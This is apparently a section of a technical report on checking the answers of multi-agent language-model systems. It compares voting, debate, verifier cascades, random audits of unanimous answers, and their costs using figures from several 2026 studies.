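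The order of the check and the vote matters most when agents are often wrong. Suppose five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and a check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The right answer wins the vote 31.7% of the time. If the system votes first and then checks the winner, it returns an answer to 37% of questions, and 81.5% of those answers are right. If it checks both answers first and then votes among those that pass, it returns an answer to 89% of questions, and 92.1% of those are right. At least one of the five agents has the right answer 92% of the time, but voting first usually discards that answer before the check.

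The example assumes that the check's results on the two answers are independent. A weak check makes both arrangements much worse. With the error rates that Iyengar measured for model judges (93% and 51%), voting first gives 46% accuracy and filtering first gives 61%. Voting first makes more sense when agents are usually right, or when each check takes an hour of an expert's time.

A system can check the answers that a debate produces, and it should keep those from every round as candidates. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, long debates eliminated some right answers that agents had given at the start. But each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If the check accepts 10% of wrong answers and a debate produces six different wrong answers, at least one passes 47% of the time, assuming the verdicts are independent.

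Routing by type would send the lease date to a database lookup, the ten-year total to a script, and the choice of heat pump to a report of how opinions divide. The agent that Han, Buntine and Shareghi describe in *VerifiAgent* works this way, first checking whether an answer is complete and consistent, then choosing a verification tool to suit the type of reasoning. A router can misclassify a claim, as the fact-checker described earlier did when it took "states" for a verb.

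### ARMOR-MAD: debating only when agents disagree

*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) uses agreement to decide which questions to debate. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus first answer independently. A program puts their answers into the same format and calculates the share of agents that gave the most common one. If that share is at least 0.67, the system skips the debate. Otherwise, the agents read one another's answers and reasoning and revise their own for up to three rounds, stopping early if all three agree. Finally, a program compares the wording of the three responses, ignores any that is too unlike the others, and picks the answer with the most weight among those that remain.

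According to Niu and Zhang, the 0.67 threshold lets the system skip the debate when two of the three agents agree. But two-thirds is slightly less than 0.67, so a program that applied the rule literally would debate every question on which the three were not unanimous. The results fit this stricter reading better, because a quarter of the questions in MMLU, a test with four options per question, went to debate, and three capable models are unlikely to pick three different options that often.

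The table compares the system with a vote on the first answers and with a debate on every question, using the same three models and 200 questions from each benchmark.

| | MATH Level 5 | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 50.5% | 93.0% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Debate on every question | 63.5% | 89.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| ARMOR-MAD | 65.5% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 81.5% |
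| Share of questions debated | 83.0% | 10.5% | 25.0% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy when the agents agreed at once | 91.2% | 99.4% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy on debated questions | 60.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 71.4% |

ARMOR-MAD's gain over voting came from different parts of the system on different benchmarks. On the competition problems of MATH Level 5, simply debating every question produced 13 of the 15 points gained. On school mathematics (GSM8K) and MMLU, debating every question was worse than voting, and the gain came from skipping debate when the agents already agreed.

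Three further tests each changed one part of the system. Triggering debate by the models' stated confidence instead of their agreement lowered accuracy on MATH Level 5 from 65.5% to 51.5%, about the same as the vote without debate. The models may have been too confident to trigger many debates. Replacing the wording comparison with a majority vote lowered accuracy on MMLU by one point, or two questions. Letting agents write their final answers in any format lowered accuracy on GSM8K by seven points, nearly as much as debating every question did. Without a common format, a program can't detect that "12" and "twelve dollars" agree.

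The comparison doesn't establish that debate was the best use of the extra calls, because Niu and Zhang did not test a larger vote of the same three models using those calls. They also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off long solutions to the competition problems. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, a limit four times as high was still low enough to give debate a false advantage.

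### HCP-MAD: two agents first, more if they can't agree

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with only two agents, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. If their independent answers match, the system returns that answer. If not, the two debate, and each is told to change its answer only after finding a specific error in its own reasoning. The debate ends when they agree or reach the limit on rounds. It also ends if they swap answers twice in a row, or if both keep their conflicting answers for two rounds in a row.

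When the pair can't agree, five more agents vote. Two solve the problem from scratch, and three review a summary of the debate. Each vote counts as 1, but if the two independent agents agree, their votes count as 4/3 each. Three unanimous reviewers still outvote them by 3 to 2.67. The bonus changes the result only by breaking a 2-2 tie, which occurs when two reviewers choose a different answer and the third chooses yet another.

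Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | MMLU (1,474 questions) | GPQA (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.3% | 54.0% |
| Two copies of one model instead of a mixed pair | 82.8% | 48.0% |
| No debate between the pair | 83.6% | 54.5% |
| No final vote by extra agents | 85.3% | 51.5% |
| Five-agent debate instead of the final vote | 86.4% | 52.5% |
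| No bonus for the independent agents | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| Debate even when the first answers match | 86.4% | 51.5% |

Using two different models instead of two copies of one model gave the largest gain, 3.5 points on MMLU and 6 on GPQA. Having the two models debate helped on MMLU but not on GPQA. The other differences are small, and 2.5 points on GPQA is only five questions.

Stopping early when the agents agree saves work, but nearly half of the system's errors on MMLU are among those early answers. The two agents agreed immediately on 80.1% of questions and were right on 92.2% of those. The other 7.8% account for about 93 of the system's roughly 200 errors. ARMOR-MAD required three models to agree, and only 14 of its 133 errors were on questions where they agreed at once, though it was tested on different questions.

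Further debate did little to correct the shared errors. When the pair debated even after giving matching answers, accuracy on MMLU rose by less than a tenth of a point, but the average number of tokens per question doubled.

### How well does disagreement show where debate will help?

Some questions are better suited to a single answer, others to a vote or a debate. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, measured how much a system could gain by choosing the right method for each question. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Each model was tested with a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate in which two agents exchanged arguments before a moderator decided. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens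 per question, but debate used far more of them than the vote did.

With Llama, debate was the best single method, at 43.7%, but at least one of the three methods was right on 57.7% of questions. Choosing the best method for each question would therefore add 14.0 points. With Ministral, the vote was best, at 49.0%, and choosing perfectly would add 13.7 points. Part of these gains is probably luck, because even three runs of the same method would sometimes disagree, and picking the right run afterwards would also raise the score. The experiment doesn't separate this luck from the benefit of matching methods to questions.

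A practical system has to choose a method without knowing the correct answer. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tried several rules based on entropy, which measures how spread out the votes are. The best rule was to debate only when all three votes differed. It beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama (95% interval −3.7 to +5.3) and 1.7 points with Ministral (−1.7 to +4.0), but neither gain was statistically significant. More complicated rules that also used the length of the question and passages did no better.

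According to the paper's abstract, the gain is small because of shared mistakes, and the vote was unanimous but wrong in 66% of the cases where debate helped. The detailed results for Llama don't support that figure. Debate corrected the vote on 47 questions, and the vote had been unanimous on 17 of them (36%), as a later passage in the paper correctly states. The share reaches 66% (31 of 47) only if it includes 14 questions on which two of the three samples agreed. For Ministral, the vote was unanimous on 5 of the 27 questions that debate corrected (19%), or 13 of 27 with partly split votes included.

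The counts also suggest a simpler explanation for why debating three-way splits helps.

| Model and vote | Questions | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate broke | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unanimous | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) | −1 |
| Llama, two against one | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) | −3 |
| Llama, three different answers | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | +14 |
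| Ministral, unanimous | 98 | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) | −3 |
| Ministral, two against one | 109 | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) | −8 |
| Ministral, three different answers | 93 | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | +5 |

Disagreement among the samples indicated how often the vote was wrong, but for each model, debate corrected a similar share of wrong votes whether or not the samples had agreed. Debate helped on three-way splits mainly because most of those votes were wrong, which left few correct ones for it to overturn.

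Asking the model to reconsider its answers didn't help either. On the 127 unanimous questions, the researchers asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and to say whether it would change that answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right, so the changes couldn't be used to decide which cases to escalate. The wording of the request may have encouraged the model to change its answers.

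### Overturning a majority

When agents are still split after a debate, a system doesn't have to take the majority's answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those. A system that chose the lone agent's answer in only those 175 cases would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

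He and colleagues trained a small statistical model to recognise such cases from 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position and how many endorsements each side received. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the reasoning, but the statistical model made the decision. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and made the decision itself, it recovered 70 right answers but wrongly overturned 94 majorities, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

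The gain of 1.71 points is probably an overestimate. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then scored. One benchmark had only 33 split questions, so a lucky threshold could make a visible difference. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points.

The vote was also wrong on about 276 questions where the lone agent was wrong too or there was no lone agent. These made up 61% of its errors. The statistical model can't correct them because, like AgentAuditor, it can only choose among the agents' answers.

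### A cascade with nine judges

A cascade is a series of stages, each handling the cases the previous one could not settle. Kohli's test of nine models on language inference provides enough detail to work out an example.

The table, calculated from Kohli's results for each vote split, shows what would happen if the system could check items against a source that was always right, starting with the closest votes and working towards wider margins. This is only an illustration, because no such source exists for these disputed items.

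| Votes for the leading answer | Items | Wrong | Share wrong | Total checks so far | Errors reached so far | Accuracy after a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 168 | 89 | 53% | 168 | 32% | 80.9% |
| 6 | 176 | 68 | 39% | 344 | 56% | 87.7% |
| 7 | 159 | 56 | 35% | 503 | 76% | 93.3% |
| 8 | 178 | 38 | 21% | 681 | 90% | 97.1% |
| 9 | 319 | 29 | 9% | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Checking every divided item takes 681 checks and covers 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%. However good the check is, accuracy can't exceed 97.1%, because the 29 unanimous errors are never checked.

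An imperfect check leaves more errors. If the check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system withholds whatever the check rejects, the system returns 75% of the answers, and 92.8% of those are right. About 54 of every 1,000 answers are then returned wrong, including 29 that were unanimous and so never checked.

If the budget doesn't cover checking every item, it makes sense here to start with the close votes, because a check of a divided item is four times as likely to find an error as a check of a unanimous one. That ratio is specific to these nine judges and these items. In a system whose agents share their evidence, unanimous votes could be more likely to be wrong than divided ones.

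### When unanimous answers deserve the first check

Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, works out when the pattern reverses. The model has nine agents that each choose between two answers. Each agent is ordinarily wrong with probability p. In a share q of cases, a shared failure, such as an outdated document that all nine agents read, raises this probability to r. In the main example, p is 20% and q is 10%. A verifier that replaces the majority's answer with its own is wrong 2% of the time, with or without a shared failure.

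The benefit of a check is the chance that the majority is wrong minus the chance that the verifier is wrong. The verifier's error rate is constant, so checks help most when the majority is most likely to be wrong. The table gives that chance for each vote split.

| Vote | Majority wrong if r is 80% | Majority wrong if r is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
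| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When a shared failure misleads each agent 80% of the time, close votes are the best ones to check. At 90%, it is better to check unanimous votes, because the failure then produces many unanimous wrong answers and few close votes, so most close votes come from ordinary cases.

The turning point follows from comparing the two ends of the table. Nearly all unanimous wrong answers come from shared failures, with probability q × r⁹. Nearly all unanimous right answers come from ordinary cases, with probability (1 − q) × (1 − p)⁹. In an ordinary case, the ratio of wrong to right majorities among 5-to-4 votes is p⁵(1 − p)⁴ to p⁴(1 − p)⁵, which simplifies to p to 1 − p. Leaving aside the few close votes that come from shared failures, a unanimous vote is the better one to check when

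(q / (1 − q)) × (r / (1 − p))⁹ > p / (1 − p)

If q is 10% and p is 20%, r must be above about 87.5% for this to hold. The full calculation, which includes the close votes from shared failures, gives a threshold of about 88.3%.

The size of the panel matters because the exponent is the number of agents. With five agents and the same p and q, unanimous votes are better to check only when r reaches about 95%. With three agents, 2-to-1 votes are better to check even if a shared failure fools every agent every time. A larger panel makes accidental unanimous errors much rarer, but it also makes unanimous right answers rarer in ordinary cases. So a unanimous vote from a large panel can be a sign that all the agents relied on the same bad source.

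Krishnamaneni compares policies that check the same share of cases, about a quarter. With r at 90%, the majority's error rate is 11.75% before any checks. Checking close votes first reduces it to 9.98%, which is worse than checking at random (9.41%). Checking the votes with the highest expected benefit, mostly the unanimous ones, reduces it to 6.73%. With r at 80%, checking close votes first is better than checking at random, with an error rate of 7.93% compared with 9.06%.

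These figures assume that the verifier doesn't share the agents' failure. If it is always wrong when the agents share a failure, and r is 80%, checking every case raises the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%. A second model that reads the same outdated lease is an example of such a verifier. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), a study of checks that run before an agent takes a consequential action, cites a proof that a program given only the agents' reports can't distinguish independent confirmations from copies of one source. The system therefore has to record where each agent got its evidence.

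The model uses no real agents, and a builder would have to estimate p, q and r. Kohli's judges don't show the reversal, since their errors become steadily rarer as the majority grows. But each of those judges used its own training to assess the same short sentences. Agents that all draw on one search result or one lead agent's summary are more exposed to the severe failures in the model.

### Spending a limited number of checks

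A system can use more than the size of the majority to decide which claims to check. Krishnamaneni reports that CAVEAT, described in a 2026 preprint by Guo, Jin and colleagues, allocates verifier calls according to how claims depend on one another and how strongly the verifiers' judgements are correlated. In the charity's briefing, the lease date affects the penalty, the total and the recommendation, so checking it first protects all three. A second verifier that tends to repeat the first one's mistakes adds little, so that call may be more useful on another claim.

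*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) takes a similar approach to repeated checks. It uses cases with known answers to estimate how much each additional verifier would add to the verdicts the system already has. It also compares checking the same items repeatedly with checking more items using the same number of calls, a choice any system with a fixed budget has to make.

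When a weaker check gives a score, the system can use it to decide whether to escalate. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a stronger check. Moving the thresholds apart sends more answers to the stronger check and reduces the weaker check's mistakes. The paper also gives a method for adjusting the thresholds during use that controls how often the weaker check accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, whatever the order or difficulty of the questions.

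Adding checks in a row helps less than multiplying their error rates suggests. If two independent checks each accept 10% of wrong answers, only 1% pass both. But suppose 8% of wrong answers fool every check of that type, and the rest each have a 2.2% chance of passing any given check. One check still accepts about 10% of wrong answers, but two checks accept about 8%, and so do a hundred. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) attributes this to survivorship, because the errors that pass early checks tend to be the ones that later checks also miss.

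A series of checks can also reject too much. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents that search for mathematical proofs, traces one failure to two cautious rules: the system required every verifier to approve, and it counted an error in running a verifier as a rejection. If each of five verifiers independently crashed or returned an unreadable verdict 5% of the time, such a system would reject 23% of correct proofs because of these errors alone. Recording "no verdict" separately from a rejection and running the verifier again would avoid this.

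Formal guarantees on the error rate can have a similar drawback. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tested a system that acts on an answer only when it can show that the risk of error is below a chosen bound, and otherwise defers. With a bound of 10%, it deferred on every question. With 15%, it acted on 74.9% of questions in BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 29.8% in MMLU-Pro. Even with a bound of 30%, it never acted on the murder mysteries of MuSR. On the benchmarks where it did act at that bound, its rate of wrong actions was under 4%, so the system was far more cautious than it needed to be to stay within the bound.

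### Random audits of unanimous answers

If a system escalates only disagreements, its operators can't tell how often its unanimous answers are wrong. They can estimate this by auditing a random sample of those answers. The audit has to use evidence that the agents didn't share, such as the latest signed amendment, or a person who can find it. The sample has to be random because the error rate among answers that look doubtful is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

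The sample size depends on the error rate the builder wants to detect. If a share u of unanimous answers is wrong, the chance that n audits find no error is (1 − u)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, n must be about 3/u.

| Error rate to detect | Audits needed | Share to audit if there are 2,000 unanimous answers a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 59 | 3% |
| 2% | 149 | 7.5% |
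| 1% | 299 | 15% |

The number of audits matters more than the percentage of answers audited. At this volume, auditing 5% of unanimous answers would detect a 2% error rate within about ten days, but a system with 100 unanimous answers a week would need more than six months. The smaller system should audit a larger share or accept slower detection. For Kohli's panel, 32 audits would probably have been enough to show that some unanimous answers were wrong.

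Finding one error isn't enough to estimate the error rate well. Measuring a 9% error rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 350 audits. Grouping the answers can make an estimate more precise if each group is sampled in proportion to its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, after grouping answers by the model's confidence. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 points when every group supplied the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when the numbers were proportional to group size. A plain random sample of 200 would typically have been off by about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling from the groups helped only slightly. For unanimous answers, grouping by shared source may be more useful, because the selective-verification model predicts severe failures among answers that share a source.

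The audit's own mistakes have to come out of the estimate. If it accepts a share s of right answers and f of wrong ones, then

estimated error rate = (share rejected − (1 − s)) / (s − f)

Consider an audit that accepts 95% of correct answers (s) and 10% of wrong ones (f). If 2% of the answers are wrong, the audit rejects 6.7% of all answers, and most of the rejected answers are correct. A builder who didn't correct for the audit's errors would think the problem was more than three times as large as it is. A person should also review each rejection before the system changes an answer.

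Audits at these rates mainly measure how often the system is wrong, since they correct only the few errors they find. The measured error rate shows whether to check more. If we ignore the verifier's own mistakes, a check is worth making when the error rate multiplied by the harm of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the check. Kohli's unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time. At that rate, every unanimous vote is worth checking if a wrong answer does more than 11 times as much harm as a check costs. Actions that the system can't undo usually meet that test.

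Finding one wrong unanimous answer can also help the system find others. Suppose an audit finds that the agents took the lease date from a superseded document. The system can next check every other answer that used that document, but only if it has kept a record of each agent's sources.

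## What does each method cost to run and to maintain?

A builder needs to know what a check costs to decide whether an answer is worth checking. For a vote or a debate, most of the cost is computing, which the builder can estimate in advance from the number of agents and the length of their answers. An external check often costs almost nothing to run but a lot to build, and someone has to keep it up to date.

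### A cost model for votes and debates

The cost depends on how many model calls the system makes, how many tokens the models read and write, and how many stages must run one after another. If three agents each write a 500-token answer, a vote takes three simultaneous calls and produces 1,500 output tokens.

If the agents then debate for two rounds, they make nine calls in three stages and write 4,500 tokens. They also have to read. In the first round of debate, each agent reads two answers of 500 tokens, or 3,000 tokens for all three agents. In the second, each reads its peers' new answers along with the old ones, which adds 6,000 tokens and brings the total to 9,000. For n agents, answers of a tokens and r rounds of debate,

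calls = n(r + 1)

output tokens = n(r + 1)a

tokens of peers' answers read = n(n − 1)a × r(r + 1)/2

stages = r + 1

Anthropic's strongest general model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. At these prices, the vote costs 6 cents and the debate 25.2 cents, including 7.2 cents for reading. If the agents see only the latest round, the debate costs 22.8 cents. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, lists two small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, at one-eightieth of these prices. With either, the vote costs less than a tenth of a cent and the debate about a third of a cent.

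The amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so large debates become expensive quickly.

| Agents | Vote | Two rounds of debate | Debate cost relative to vote | Share of debate cost spent on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.06 | $0.25 | 4.2 times | 29% |
| 5 | $0.10 | $0.54 | 5.4 times | 44% |
| 10 | $0.20 | $1.68 | 8.4 times | 64% |

These figures leave out the reasoning that many current models generate before they answer. If each call adds 5,000 reasoning tokens at the output price, the three-agent vote costs 66 cents and the debate $2.05. The debate is then only 3.1 times as expensive, because the number of calls affects the total more than the amount of text the agents read. Reasoning effort can affect cost more than the choice of method. When Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra for the same drawing at two effort settings, the drawing cost 11.55 cents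 at "high" and 88.71 cents at "max".

The figures also leave out the question and any documents that come with it. If every agent reads a 20,000-token lease file on each call, the vote costs 54 cents and the debate $1.69, excluding reasoning tokens. Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text reloaded from a cache. If the second and third stages can reload the file this way, the debate costs about 76 cents, plus any charge for storing the file.

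Delay depends on the slowest agent in each stage. Suppose a call usually takes 20 seconds, but one in ten takes 60. On average, a single agent then takes 24 seconds, a vote of three agents takes 31, and the debate takes 93. The extra time matters to a customer waiting for a reply but hardly at all to a charity that wants its briefing by the morning.

### Stopping a vote once it is decided

A vote doesn't always need every agent's answer. Once five of nine agents agree, the other four can't change the result. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, describe a system that uses this fact. It calls five of its nine agents at once, then adds one at a time until

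votes for the leading answer > votes for the runner-up + agents not yet called

If the first five votes split 4 to 1, for example, a sixth vote for the leading answer decides the result, because the three remaining votes could bring the other answer to only 4. The system first calls the agents that most often agreed with the final vote on similar past questions.

On five benchmarks, with nine models that included GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, EMS made 5.84 calls per question on average instead of 9. It used 4,123 tokens instead of 7,381, and average accuracy stayed at 87.0%. Most of the saving came from the stopping rule rather than the choice of agents. With the agents in random order, the rule cut the calls to 6.32 and the tokens to 5,121. A vote of five random agents without the rule lowered accuracy to 85.6%.

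EMS saves fewer model calls on hard questions. The first five agents settled 90% of school mathematics questions but only a third of the science questions in GPQA. On a set of algebra problems, EMS cut the calculated delay from 26.3 to 14.2 seconds, even though it called any extra agents one after another. A full vote has to wait for the slowest of nine models, and EMS usually doesn't call all nine.

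The paper also reports that stopping early gave wrong answers to seven GPQA questions that the full vote would have answered correctly. This can't happen under the stopping rule if each agent gives the same answer whether or not the vote stops early, so the comparison may have used separate runs or a looser rule.

Stopping early also hides the size of the majority, which a system may need when it decides what to escalate. If the agents answer in random order, 44% of votes that would have ended 8 to 1 stop at 5 to 0 and look unanimous. In Kohli's panel, 8-to-1 votes were wrong 21% of the time and unanimous ones 9%. A builder who relies on that difference has to pay for the remaining votes, but they add little information for the money. Going from five judges to nine raised the cost of Kohli's panel by 80% and its effective number of votes by only 11%.

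### Is it cheaper for agents to revise alone?

Agents can also reconsider their answers without reading anyone else's. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared this "isolated self-correction" with debate. In each test, ten copies of a small model answered a question and revised their answers twice, then a vote chose the final answer. In the debates, each agent saw short versions of the other nine agents' answers before revising.

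The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The last column gives the cost of debate relative to self-correction, assuming output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model and test | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with debate | Tokens alone | Tokens with debate | Relative cost of debate |
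|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 61.0% | 58.8% | 5,396 | 18,240 | 1.9 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 48.3% | 20.7% | 10,707 | 23,816 | 1.8 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 41.0% | 39.3% | 5,335 | 17,809 | 1.9 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6,170 | 17,401 | 1.5 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 65.3% | 62.0% | 12,831 | 28,631 | 2.1 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7,009 | 18,723 | 1.4 times |

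Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was less accurate in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. The price difference is smaller than the token difference because most of the extra tokens are input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. The token counts appear to cover only the final round, since they are only large enough for about one answer per agent, so a complete run would use more.

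Showing each agent fewer answers reduced token use without lowering accuracy. When Qwen's agents each saw answers from two peers instead of nine, debate on GSM-Hard used 8,251 tokens and scored 59.7%. On the same test, Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with self-correction.

The 28-point loss for Ministral is unusual. A limit on answer length may have contributed to a similar loss on MMLU-Hard, where debate trailed by 26 points. The limit of 350 tokens left 82% of Ministral's final-round debate answers unusable, and raising it to 1,024 tokens shrank the gap to 3 points. The GSM-Hard results kept the 350-token limit, but fewer than 1% of answers there were unusable.

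The experiment also gave the agents an unusual reason to revise, because their first prompt limited them to four lines. At least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard problems, so no vote on those answers could have reached the 61.0% that followed self-correction. A vote among agents allowed to write longer answers might have done much better, which would fit the matched-budget results for debate.

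Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a single agent with ten times the usual output allowance and a prompt to check its work. With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, it scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401 tokens. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, it scored 43.5%, 15 points below debate, although they describe it as comparable to debate or better.

### Building an external check

Comparing a date with a database record or running a short test takes very little computing. Most of the work comes earlier, when someone writes the tests, states the requirement precisely or decides which documents count as authoritative. Published figures for this work are rare, so the following example is only an illustration.

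Suppose a developer who costs $600 a day spends two days writing a check. The check costs $12 per answer if the system uses it on 100 answers, and 1.2 cents per answer if it uses it on 100,000. It becomes cheaper than the 6-cent vote after 20,000 answers. A charity that needs one briefing is therefore better off asking someone to read the lease, while a company that manages thousands of leases is better off building the lookup.

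A computer can recheck a finished formal proof with little computation, but an expert still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which can run to thousands of lines. In a source collection, someone has to link each amendment to the original contract. Otherwise, the system may retrieve the right kind of document but take the wrong date from it.

Training a verifier requires labelled examples. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, which cost about $4,000, to train a model judge. The same number would cost $20 at GPT-6 Luna's prices if each judgement involved reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200. But these labels are another model's judgements. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud et al.) points out that people still have to label examples to show how good the judge is, which is expensive in fields like clinical text.

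Some projects have a model supply most of the labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 directories in a test of code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. This saves expert time, but agreement with the labels is then mostly agreement with a model.

### What a model update changes

A builder who replaces one model in a panel can't assume the old measurements still apply. Kohli's confidence interval for the effective number of votes covers only the nine judges and one dataset tested. A new model may share more of the panel's mistakes even if it is more accurate, so a majority that was once large enough to justify skipping a check may no longer be.

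Thresholds based on a judge's scores are especially vulnerable when the judge model changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that such a change is likely to shift scores for single answers more than choices between two answers. If the new judge generally gives higher scores, a cut-off of 0.8 will let more wrong answers through, and the system's output will still look normal.

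In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how an unchanged judge's accuracy shifts as the models it judges improve. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using competition mathematics answers from models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then gave the judges answers from stronger, mostly newer models that solved 42% to 50%. The judges' accuracy fell in all nine combinations of base model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

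Training new judges on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. A builder may be able to update the old judge instead. With one training method, further training on the new answers closed almost all of the gap for two of the three base models and about half for the third. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points, so a retrained judge may need new questions as well as new answers.

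Measuring a check again after an update can take thousands of labels. To estimate a false acceptance rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, a builder needs roughly 385 wrong answers. If the agents are wrong 10% of the time, someone has to label about 3,850 answers to find them, which takes about 320 hours at five minutes each. The number of labels needed rises as the agents improve. Reusing wrong answers from an older model would reduce the labeling but could make the check look too good, because stronger models' mistakes are often harder to catch.

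Suppliers can also change a system's costs or stop it from working. The prices of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, were due to double on 1 December 2026. One of Willison's automated jobs failed when GitHub closed the service the job used to call its models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) warns that prompt length, hidden reasoning and new prices can all change its cost comparison between cheap and leading judges.

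### Tests, sources and experts go out of date

Tests and source collections go out of date, though there is little published evidence on how quickly. Suppose the charity's energy supplier changes its tariff and nobody updates the system's copy. The check will then reject totals based on the new price and accept totals based on the old one. Someone will probably notice the wrong rejections and complain, but the wrongly accepted totals can go unnoticed for months. Schemas can also go out of date. If the supplier adds a standing charge and the cost table has no field for it, totals will be too low even when every field is filled in.

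Because of these failures, each check needs an owner and an event that triggers it. For example, a signed amendment should trigger an update to the lease record, and a new tariff should trigger a recalculation of every total that used the old one. Checking the whole collection once a year would leave a date or price wrong for up to a year.

Expert judgement is harder to refresh. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared models with experts on business decisions, notes that an organisation gradually loses access to the experts who took part. Adding newer models then becomes impractical without repeating the whole study, and a different group of experts would produce different numbers. Rubrics also need updating when the charity's priorities change, because scores under an old rubric will keep favouring the old priorities. *llm judges arent the shortcut you think* (softwaredoug, 2025), a consultant's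 account of using judges to improve search engines, reports that the judges themselves need data and monitoring.

### How many human labels can a model judge replace?

A builder could try to spend less on human labels by combining a few of them with many verdicts from a model judge. Suppose the judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. People have also labelled 200 of those answers, and on these the judge approves 86% while people approve 80%. The judge's approval rate is therefore 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the system's accuracy is 79%.

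Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much this correction can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, with each verdict scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

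A judge can agree with people 90% of the time and still provide no information about which answers are wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer will reach that level of agreement. The table applies the formula to error rates from earlier examples.

| Check and system | Agreement with the truth | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones; system is right 70% of the time | 93.5% | 704 labels |
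| Accepts 93% and 51%, like the average model judge Iyengar measured; system is right 70% of the time | 79.8% | 261 labels |
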